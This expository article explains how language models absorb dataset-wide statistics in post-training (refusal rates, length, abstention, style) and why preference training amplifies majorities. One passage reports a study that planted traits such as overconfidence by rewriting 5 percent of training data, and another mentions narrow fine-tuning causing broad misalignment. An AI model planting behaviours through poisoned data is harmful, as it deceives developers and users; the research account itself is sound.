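# What language models learn from the overall statistics of their post-training data

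## Post-training data and the properties of the whole set

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. In post-training, they train it further on a far smaller and more deliberate collection of examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The model can learn from each example and also from properties of the whole collection, such as the typical length and tone of the answers and how often they include refusals or admissions of ignorance. It can pick up these properties even when nobody chose them and every example looks fine on its own.

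### From base model to assistant

A base model continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained descendant of Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models give the correct answer, but post-training changed the text around it.

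Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Its data are prompts paired with example responses. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but here the text is the example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts, with responses written by contractors.

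Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected by a person or a language model. Developers train a reward model on these entries to give any response a single score for quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only prompts and a source of rewards. The model writes its own responses, the reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts for this stage, without human labels. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training compares each response's reward with those of its group. Since an RL dataset of this kind contains no answers, it has no average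 answer length for the model to copy. Any pressure toward longer or shorter answers must come from the rewards and, if a reward model supplies them, from the preference data used to train it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) introduced a method that uses the same chosen and rejected pairs but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. It uses a simple cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for misjudging a probability. Lambert points out that SFT updates the model token by token toward one given response, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

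Post-training recipes have become more complex since InstructGPT. According to Lambert, a popular design by 2026 is to train several specialist models with SFT and RL and then have one final model learn from all of them, though laboratories' methods differ widely. The datasets have grown as well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data are fully public. The SFT set for the Instruct version contains 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources, too many for anyone to read, and the DPO set contains another 259,922. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, observe that people curate each source with a particular goal in mind and may never audit the assembled set.

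### Three kinds of statistic

A dataset-level statistic is a quantity computed over many training examples, such as their mean length or the share that contain refusals. Three kinds need separate names because a dataset can look harmless by one and unbalanced by another.

An overall rate is the share of all examples that have some property. Three safety collections supply 110,295 prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data, about 5 percent of the set, and 26,671 prompts in its DPO data, about 10 percent. Measuring the refusal rate requires counting refusals among the responses, because the response to a prompt from a safety collection may not be a refusal.

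A conditional rate is the same fraction computed only over examples whose prompts share some feature. Murray and colleagues counted roughly 2,000 appearances of the word "elucidate" in the data for Tülu 3 and traced 85 percent of them to a single coding dataset. So coding tasks are much more common among prompts with that word than in the whole set, and the finished model sometimes responds to ornate language with code the user didn't ask for.

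Preference data also have an average difference for each measurable property, which is its value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one, averaged over all pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a mean length of about 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of 16 characters, or less than 2 percent. Chosen responses could be slightly longer in most pairs or much longer in a minority of them to produce this average.

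The same data show that a behaviour can be very common overall even when the labels, on average, hardly favour or disfavour it. By the paper's measure, refusals made up around 72 to 73 percent of the chosen responses and almost exactly the same share of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen responses would therefore train the model mostly on refusals, while preference training on the pairs would give it almost no average push to refuse more or less than before.

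Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) note in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that a higher rate of refusal among chosen responses does not show whether the data reward refusals in the right places. The labels might favour refusing dangerous requests, which developers usually want, or refusing ordinary requests for advice, which is over-refusal. By the same reasoning, a dataset that rewarded refusal on harmless prompts and punished it on dangerous ones could show no overall difference in refusal rate between chosen and rejected responses. The pattern would appear only if the difference were computed separately for each kind of prompt.

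### Learning a rate and learning a reason

Suppose a developer has 1,000 question-answer pairs for SFT. The base model can already answer 800 of the questions. The other 200 are unfamiliar, meaning they require knowledge the base model lacks, and the developer has replaced their answers with "I don't know". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) states the ideal behind such labels, which is that a model should decline unanswerable questions and answer those within its knowledge.

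Now move the 200 labels. Pick 200 questions at random from the full thousand, give those "I don't know", and restore the correct answers everywhere else. On average the labels spread themselves like this:

| Questions | Number | "I don't know" before | "I don't know" after, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model can answer | 800 | 0 | 160 |
| The base model cannot answer | 200 | 200 | 40 |
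| Whole set | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The overall rate of "I don't know" answers is unchanged, and so is their wording. Before the change, "I don't know" followed 100 percent of the unfamiliar questions and none of the familiar ones. Afterwards it follows about 20 percent of each, so abstaining is no longer linked to not knowing.

At the extremes, one model might learn to abstain when it lacks the answer, and another might learn only to abstain one time in five. On 1,000 new questions with the original mix, both abstain about 200 times, so counting abstentions doesn't distinguish them. But the second model abstains on about 160 questions it could have answered and attempts about 160 that it cannot answer. A different mix makes the counts differ. If half the new questions are unfamiliar, the first model abstains 500 times, while the second still abstains about 200 times.

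A model can learn either lesson from the original labels. Shuffling removes any reason for a question to have the label, so a model can only match the label's rate or memorize which questions have it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did a similar relabelling in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, and the abstentions of the model trained on randomly placed labels did not follow what it knew.

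The conditional rate that matters in this example depends on what a particular base model knows, which can't be determined from the text of the 1,000 pairs. A set labelled perfectly for one model is partly mislabelled for a stronger one, so developers have to test the model before they write the labels. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) examines a procedure in which developers measure the model's correctness on each question and substitute "I don't know" wherever correctness falls below a threshold.

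Real labels of this sort are never as clean as the 800 and 200 above. Two questions that the model represents almost identically can fall on opposite sides of the threshold and get opposite labels. The model also changes during SFT, so it may become able to answer a question that is still labeled for abstention. According to the paper, both conflicts cause models to decline questions they could answer. So a developer can label examples for the right reason and still produce data that doesn't reflect that reason clearly.

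### Neighbouring problems

Training data can cause other problems, which need different remedies. One is memorization, in which a model reproduces a particular passage it has seen. *WildTrace* studies the related problem of detecting whether given examples were in the post-training data. A rate depends very little on any single text. Deleting one of the 200 "I don't know" pairs from the set of 1,000 leaves 199 of 999, which lowers the rate from 20 percent to 19.9 percent.

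A fact-checker can find and correct a wrong fact in a particular answer, but fact-checking won't reveal that the answers in a set are generally too long.

Poisoning is the deliberate planting of a behaviour through training data. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by trying to give a model traits such as overconfidence or formality. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the SFT prompts in Olmo 3's data and made slanted preference pairs for 5 percent of the DPO prompts. The model acquired the traits. This result is also relevant to patterns that enter the data by accident, since a model has no access to the motive behind its data.

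Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned far outside that task. Murray and colleagues distinguish their own subject from this one. Betley and colleagues' result is surprising because the misbehaviour spreads so far beyond the corrupted examples. By contrast, the lengths, tones and refusal rates that a model learns are already in its training data, where anyone can find them by counting.

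### When a lesson is unintended

A dataset might contain only answers that are correct, well written, four paragraphs long and completely certain. A reviewer who reads them one at a time will rightly approve each one, but the set will have no short answers to simple questions and no examples of a writer being unsure. A study by Kang and colleagues gives a reason to worry about the certainty in particular. When they trained a model on the correct answer to every question, it did well on familiar questions but gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The training answers were true, but when the training questions were unfamiliar, the easiest thing for the model to learn was to give an answer.

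Developers want models to learn many of these overall properties. For example, they want a model to learn politeness from a set in which every answer is polite. The change from the rambling base model to the concise answer about President Bush is also a change of format and tone, and Lambert describes style as central to the purpose of preference training.

Ouyang and colleagues want a model to act on its user's explicit intentions, such as the instructions in the prompt, and on implicit ones, such as staying truthful. The same distinction applies to the developers who assemble the training data. Their explicit aims are what they set out to teach, and their implicit aims are what they would say they wanted if someone showed them the model's behaviour and asked. A lesson is unintended when the model acquires a property that its developers did not set out to teach and would not endorse in the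 situations where it appears. Habits that the developers did not choose but have no view on, such as frequent use of a harmless word, fall outside this definition and are hard to call failures.

The same statistical property of a dataset can be useful in one situation and undesirable in another. Ettinger and colleagues found that the chosen responses in their preference data tended to be longer than the rejected ones, and that models often learn this along with the intended signal about quality. They judged the extra length useful for reasoning tasks but undesirable in everyday chat, so they filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs to keep the length gap within 100 tokens.

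It also matters whose intentions the data reflects. Movva, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators behind two other preference datasets disfavour them. Voters on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Those votes may record exactly what the voters wanted, but a model trained on them can still learn something its developer never intended.

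The model is plainly meant to learn good writing from the set of long, confident answers. The length suits only some prompts. The confidence is appropriate when the model can answer correctly, but nothing in the set marks which questions those are. Murray and colleagues point out that post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show all the conditions under which it should. Adding a caveat to every answer would not show when confidence is appropriate either. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT could give long, hedging answers to simple questions.

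## Why training reproduces frequencies and amplifies preferences

Suppose 60 percent of the answers in an SFT set are long, and length can't be predicted from the prompt. A model then minimizes the training loss by writing long answers 60 percent of the time. If long answers instead win 60 percent of the comparisons in a preference dataset, the best model under a standard training objective may write long answers 98 percent of the time. Both figures are calculated, and experiments support the first more directly than the second.

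### Matching the frequencies in the data

During SFT, the model assigns a probability to each token of the example response, and training lowers the average cross-entropy loss. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is about 0.11 for a token with probability 0.9 and 4.61 for one with probability 0.01.

Take 1,000 examples, 120 of which contain refusals, and suppose the model cannot tell which prompts lead to them. It has to use one refusal probability, p, for all 1,000. If each response is treated as a single choice between refusing and answering, the average loss is

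L(p) = −0.12 ln p − 0.88 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.12/p + 0.88/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = 0.12. The loss is 0.367 there, compared with 0.693 for a model that refuses half the time and 0.561 for one that refuses 1 percent of the time. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit because the model assigns ever lower probability to the 120 refusals.

The result holds for any number of possible responses. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the data is and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data's distribution and the model's, which measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are identical.

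The refusal rate a model learns for a prompt depends on which features of the prompt it can detect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts share a detectable feature, and 90 of those have refusals, while only 30 of the other 900 do. The model now minimizes loss by refusing 90 percent of the time in the small group and 3.3 percent of the time in the large one. The overall rate is still 12 percent, but only as the weighted average of these two rates. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a related argument to explain why a base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy. The argument is that if the two didn't match, an easy reduction in loss would still be available.

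Language models approach the target frequencies when trained on suitable data. Zhang and colleagues asked three chat models for a random number from one to ten, and two of them put more than 60 percent of their probability on five. After fine-tuning toward equal probabilities, all three produced every number, with entropies of 2.28 to 2.30 against a maximum of 2.30. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. One was closer to ordinary SFT than Zhang and colleagues' approach, because it used the usual cross-entropy loss on answers drawn at random from a mathematical distribution. Across 12 models, both methods cut the gap between the models' outputs and the target by a median factor of two to four, even for kinds of distribution absent from training, but some models became worse at arithmetic.

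Baldelli and colleagues gave the model 16 fresh answers to every prompt in each pass through the data. Most SFT sets have only one response per prompt, so that response has an observed frequency of 100 percent for its prompt. *SED-SFT* (2026) describes how cross-entropy then drives the model toward that response and reduces the variety of its outputs. In the refusal example, matching the 12 percent rate gives the lowest possible loss, 0.367, only while the model treats the prompts alike. A model that memorized which 120 prompts had refusals could bring its loss close to zero.

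The result of SFT also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that wrong answers a base model gives with high confidence tend to be hard to correct during fine-tuning. Training moves the model toward the minimum of the loss, but a short run may not reach it.

Contradictory data provide a more direct test, because memorizing cannot remove the conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that four models fine-tuned on conflicting answers gave the two nearly equal probability, for example 43 and 41 percent in GPT-2 XL. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between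 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the probability, and closer to half when the two solutions had the same length. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent. Frequency matching is therefore a good first approximation for consistent patterns, such as a house style or a standard refusal, but scattered errors can get less probability than their share of the data.

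### Turning a tendency into a habit

A model that has learned a 60 percent tendency will show it about 60 percent of the time if the software samples each token according to the model's probabilities. Many applications don't sample this way. Greedy decoding, for example, always picks the most likely token. If 60 percent of the training answers open with "Certainly" and the model has learned that rate, greedy decoding will open every answer with "Certainly".

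Temperature controls where sampling falls between these extremes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature below one makes large probabilities larger and small ones smaller, and that sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero. For two options, the software raises the odds to the power of one over the temperature. A 60 percent option has odds of 1.5 to 1, so it appears 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98 percent of the time at 0.1.

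*B-score* (2025) shows this with GPT-4o, which favoured 7 when asked for a random digit. At temperature zero, the model always gave its most likely answer. Raising the temperature spread the answers out, but the model still chose 7 about 40 percent of the time at the highest setting tested. So decoding can exaggerate a tendency, but raising the temperature may not remove one that is already strong. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) had earlier found a similar effect in GPT-2, where greedy decoding gave disproportionately high bias ratios between text about women and text about men.

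Greedy decoding can either eliminate the 12 percent refusal rate from the earlier example or raise it to 100 percent, depending on how the responses begin. Suppose all 120 refusals open with "Sorry", while the 880 answers are spread evenly over 20 different opening words. Each of those words has a probability of 4.4 percent, compared with 12 percent for "Sorry", so "Sorry" is the most likely first token and the model refuses every time. Krestnikov warns of the same effect in comparisons of right and wrong answers, where a model that only copies frequencies can seem to prefer the truth because the errors take many forms.

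### The blind guess on unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues applied the frequency argument to unfamiliar examples in particular. When a base model has the relevant knowledge, its internal representations already connect the question to the answer, and fine-tuning can build on that. For an unfamiliar question there is little to build on. The model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of response such questions usually receive. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

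P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes the sum of L(P, s) over all unfamiliar examples

Here s is the training signal for an example, such as a target response in SFT or a reward function in RL. P has to be the same for every question. In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of target responses for the unfamiliar examples, by the same calculation that gave 12 percent above. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

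They tested the prediction in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. The first test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second model, half of those answers were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both cases. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward 25 percent for each letter, and the second toward an even split between B and C. The second model's knowledge of the subjects can't easily explain its result.

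Kang and colleagues tested abstention on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained a model with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions and correct answers to the rest. This model answered "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. The model from the relabelling test described earlier, which was trained with as many "I don't know" labels but on random questions, showed no such trend.

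### Rewards that favour guessing or abstaining

In RL, the blind guess is instead the response that earns the highest average reward when the model has nothing else to go on. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One scheme gave −3 for abstaining, and the other gave 0.

A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

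0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

This is better than −3 and worse than 0. If abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer, the model should guess. If abstaining is free, it should abstain. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average:

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 |
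|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 50% | −0.50 | Answer | Abstain |
| 60% | 0 | Answer | Either |
| 80% | +1.00 | Answer | Answer |

When abstaining is free, answering has a higher expected reward only if the model is more than 60 percent confident. When abstaining is penalized with a reward of −3, answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right. The trained models followed this pattern on both MMLU and TriviaQA. As questions became less familiar, the models abstained more if abstaining was free and guessed at random more if it was penalized. In theory, the contrast is less clear for TriviaQA, because a blind guess at an open question is almost never right, so its average reward is barely above the −3 for abstaining.

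Training on rewards also differs from SFT when the correct answers are unevenly distributed. Suppose B were correct for 40 percent of the unfamiliar questions and each other letter for 20 percent. A model trained with SFT would guess B 40 percent of the time. Under the rewards above, guessing B earns −1 on average and guessing any other letter earns −2. If abstaining earns −3, a model maximizes its average reward by guessing B every time.

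Reward models can also fall back on a default score, learned from their training data, when a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to familiar questions. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were all right, the models drifted toward high scores on unfamiliar test questions, whether or not the answers were right, and when they were all wrong, the models drifted toward low scores.

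A reward model that is generous about things it cannot check will teach a language model to make things up. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on responses written by Llama 2 7B itself, the same base model that the reward model was built on. The facts it lacked were then also facts the writer lacked, so unfamiliar responses mostly came with low scores. They compared it with a reward model trained on responses from GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of generated facts that were true when the models wrote short biographies and plot summaries:

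| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards wrote less about unfamiliar subjects than the SFT model did. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with conservative rewards wrote one vaguer sentence about short films with puppets.

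These experiments are strong evidence that labels on unfamiliar examples steer behaviour, because Kang and colleagues changed the labels and held the other training details fixed. Their division into familiar and unfamiliar is rough, though. In the MMLU fine-tuning data, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 percent, so the model could partly answer many of the "unfamiliar" questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, and that they studied models fine-tuned for single tasks.

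Later work also supports this, though it doesn't repeat the test exactly. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) reports that, in every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuned models were more likely to give a coarser answer where the base model's confidence was low. The training was meant to produce this, so the result shows that a model can match its level of detail to its knowledge, but not that it will do so by accident. In *Stick to What You Know*, the model that abstained most often on factual questions also caught more of the unanswerable questions in a separate test. This is weaker support because a model that abstains more overall will catch more of them anyway.

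### How preference training amplifies a majority

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability of winning. For a long answer and a short one,

P(long wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_long − r_short)))

Suppose length is the only thing that affects the comparisons, and long answers beat short ones 60 percent of the time. Reward models are trained with cross-entropy too, so the best fit predicts 60 percent. To do so, it must give long answers a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the best-fitting reward for the true distribution of comparisons reproduces that distribution, so training has not yet amplified the preference.

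The amplification comes from the next stage, which trains the language model, or "policy", to earn reward. A common objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. For one prompt, write π₀(y) for the old probability of response y, π(y) for the new one and r(y) for its reward. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

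r(y) − β (ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is another constant that makes the total one. Bhalla and colleagues call this an "exponential tilt" of the old policy. Dividing the formula for long answers by the one for short answers removes Z:

new odds of a long answer = old odds × exp((r_long − r_short)/β)

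A reward gap of ln 1.5 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5 to the power 10, or about 57.7. If the old policy wrote long answers half the time, the best new policy writes them 98.3 percent of the time. SFT on a set with 60 percent long answers would produce a model that writes them 60 percent of the time.

Training goes this far because the penalty is small compared with the reward. If a short answer has a reward of zero, a policy that gives 60 percent long answers has an average reward of 0.243 and a penalty of 0.002, for a total of 0.241. At 98.3 percent, the average reward is 0.399 and the penalty is 0.061, for a total of 0.338. Going to 100 percent would raise the penalty slightly more than the reward.

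The outcome depends on β and on where the old policy started:

| β | Long answers, starting from 50% | Long answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

If β = 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability, preference training reproduces the 60 percent exactly. *RLVF* (2024) similarly shows that β = 1 recovers the preferred distribution, while smaller values exaggerate its difference from the other distribution. Xiao and colleagues stress that an exact match also requires equal starting probabilities, which real language models almost never have. When they sampled pairs of responses from their starting models, one response was often far more probable than the other.

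Training can amplify even a tiny majority. If long answers win only 51 percent of comparisons, training with β = 0.1 takes a model that gave long answers half the time to about 60 percent. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority preference almost disappears, "preference collapse."

The calculation also applies to DPO, which aims at the same optimum. It applies to automatic rewards too, but the effect is different when responses receive equal rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that two such responses keep their old odds at the optimum. If a checker gives every correct solution the same score, the formula favours correct solutions over wrong ones but leaves any imbalance among the correct ones unchanged.

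Developers often treat the penalty as a safeguard against this kind of narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a policy can match the objective perfectly and still concentrate on very few responses, because small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only opposes. Both are right about the formula. A large enough β does limit the narrowing, but the model then learns less from the rewards.

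### Why real runs fall short of the optimum

The 98 percent figure assumes that length is the only property that affects the comparisons, the reward model fits them exactly, β stays fixed, and training continues until the policy reaches the optimum. Real preference data violate the first assumption because long answers also differ from short ones in accuracy, detail and many other properties. Bhalla and colleagues show that if the rewarded properties are statistically independent, the reward splits into a sum of separate terms, including terms for properties nobody meant to reward. Length would then have its own multiplier. When properties are correlated, the reward doesn't split as cleanly, and a 60 percent win rate for long answers isn't enough to determine how much of the reward is due to length itself.

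The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Their RL run trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with β = 0.02. Taken literally, that β means a reward gap of ln 1.5 would multiply the odds by 1.5^50, or more than 600 million. Training for 600 steps is very unlikely to change the odds that much.

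Developers also stop training early on purpose, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the imbalance, though it leaves the target unchanged. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, so the final policy reflects that choice more than any starting value of β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) offers a way to compare runs with the same reward and β, because the average reward minus the penalty rises exactly as the policy gets closer to the optimum. The formula predicts which way a preference will push a model and how strongly, but not the share of long answers after a particular run.

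SFT can change a model more than preference training does. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 96 prompts to 105 language models, measured how much their answers agreed, and tracked several open models through each stage of post-training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23 percent in the base model to 54 percent after SFT. DPO and RL changed little after that, and in Tülu 3 8B they moved the answers slightly away from the common ones. Part of the increase at SFT comes from learning to answer questions at all. But SFT is also the first stage that trains a model on a large set of responses with shared habits, and if those responses are narrow, copying them accurately is enough to narrow the model's answers.

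## Why style is learned faster than facts

A model matches some frequencies in its training data faster than others. After a few thousand documents, it can pick up a tone or format that every example shares, long before it has learned much of what those documents say. Style is learned faster because every example reinforces it and a small change to the network is enough to produce it. It is less clear whether facts are also harder to learn for some deeper reason.

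### One change that helps every example

For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model's weights to lower the loss on that example. It adds up the gradients from many examples and takes a small step in the combined direction. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, works through a case with two examples, a and b. There are two equally good ways to lower the loss on each one. The first helps both examples, and the second helps only the example itself. The combined gradient is

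g = g_a + 2g_ab + g_b

where g_ab is the shared part and the other two terms are the separate parts. The step is twice as large in the shared direction as in either of the others.

Suppose that 1,000 training answers are all formal and each contains a different fact. If each answer pushes the weights equally toward formality and toward its own fact, one pass through the data pushes them 1,000 times as hard toward formality as toward any single fact. Real gradients are less uniform, but the imbalance should still grow with the number of examples that share the style.

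Chatterjee tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. He scrambled the labels on some of the training images, which gave those images less in common with the rest. The network eventually fitted all of them, but it learned the correctly labelled images faster. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that an example is easy when its gradient aligns with those of many others, so its difficulty depends partly on the rest of the dataset. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) counters that this holds only at the very beginning of training, because a few difficult examples dominate the gradient once the model handles the ordinary ones. Even so, the model would still learn the shared style first, and the style's effect on the gradient would shrink as the model's use of it approached its frequency in the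 data.

Learning a style also takes only a small change to the network. A network's activations are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, called a steering vector, can change the model's behaviour on many prompts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios. They trained only a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Apart from size and sign, the adapter added nearly the same vector whether the text was a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A single steering vector trained in place of the adapter worked at least as well.

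The same method can teach a fact. Wang and colleagues replaced a city's name with a codename and trained the model on the distances and directions between that city and others. Adding a vector only at the codename taught the model to identify the city at least as well as an adapter did. But this vector is useful only when the codename appears, so a thousand unrelated facts would presumably need many such changes, whereas a single change is enough to teach a tone.

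The base model's training data also usually includes the style, since web text contains both research papers and rap lyrics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors matched full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and mathematics dataset tested. This fits the assumption that a steering vector can strengthen what a model already has but cannot add anything new.

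### Measuring style, topic and facts separately

An early measurement of the difference came from Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The abstracts share a topic and an academic style but contain a great many different facts. To find out which of these the models were learning, Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only one property changed at a time. One of the originals was about myeloid sarcoma, a mass of immature blood-forming cells:

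| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Topic | An academic abstract with the same structure, about financial fraud |
| Facts | A biomedical abstract with the same structure, about an invented "femoral carcinoma" |
| Style | The same medical content in casual language, or as a rap |

When two versions differ only in style, any difference in the probability that a model gives them must come from style. Zhang and Wu therefore estimated

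log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ average log p(original) − average log p(casual version)

Llama 2 13B, for example, had a perplexity of 5.66 on the original abstracts and 6.20 on the casual versions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model's loss was ln(6.20/5.66), or about 0.09 per token, lower on the academic style. If this gap grows during fine-tuning, the model has shifted toward academic writing. Human annotators checked 100 texts of each kind and judged at least 93 of each 100 to be good rewrites.

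Style and topic accounted for most of the fall in loss on PubMed and most of the rise in loss on ordinary web text, a sign of forgetting. Fact learning increased steadily with more data but accounted for only a small part of these changes. After training on a million abstracts, Llama 2 7B's average score on six medical subjects from MMLU had risen only from 47.1 to 48.7 percent. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites several other studies that found fine-tuning slow to teach new facts.

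The shift in style and topic was strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, where it appeared after training on 1,000 to 10,000 documents. The model has little context at that point, so it relies more on its default style and topic. Later in a document, the preceding text shows the style and topic, so the default matters less. Zhang and Wu found a weaker shift there, which kept growing with more training.

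Training only about 0.02 percent of Llama 2 7B's parameters, or roughly 1.4 million out of 7 billion, shifted style and topic about as much as training all of them. With large amounts of data, however, this limit severely reduced how well the model learned facts. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, strengthened the shift in style and topic but did not help the model learn more facts. It also did more damage to general ability. After a million abstracts, the model's overall MMLU score was 46.5 percent at the lowest of three learning rates and 42.1 percent at the highest, compared with 46.6 percent before fine-tuning.

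Zhang and Wu found the same pattern with court opinions and, less strongly, with Amazon reviews of car products. The reviews vary more in style, and the models shifted less toward the reviews' style, as the gradient argument predicts.

These results are good evidence about what fine-tuning changes most, but weaker evidence that facts are inherently hard to learn. An academic tone affects almost every sentence of an abstract, while a fact may affect only a few words, so style would account for more of the loss even if the model learned both equally well. The models also trained on whole documents rather than answers to prompts, although SFT uses the same loss function.

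### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning makes one change that helps with every training example, that change may also appear when the model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such a change in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as documents containing false facts about baking or examples of risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each position.

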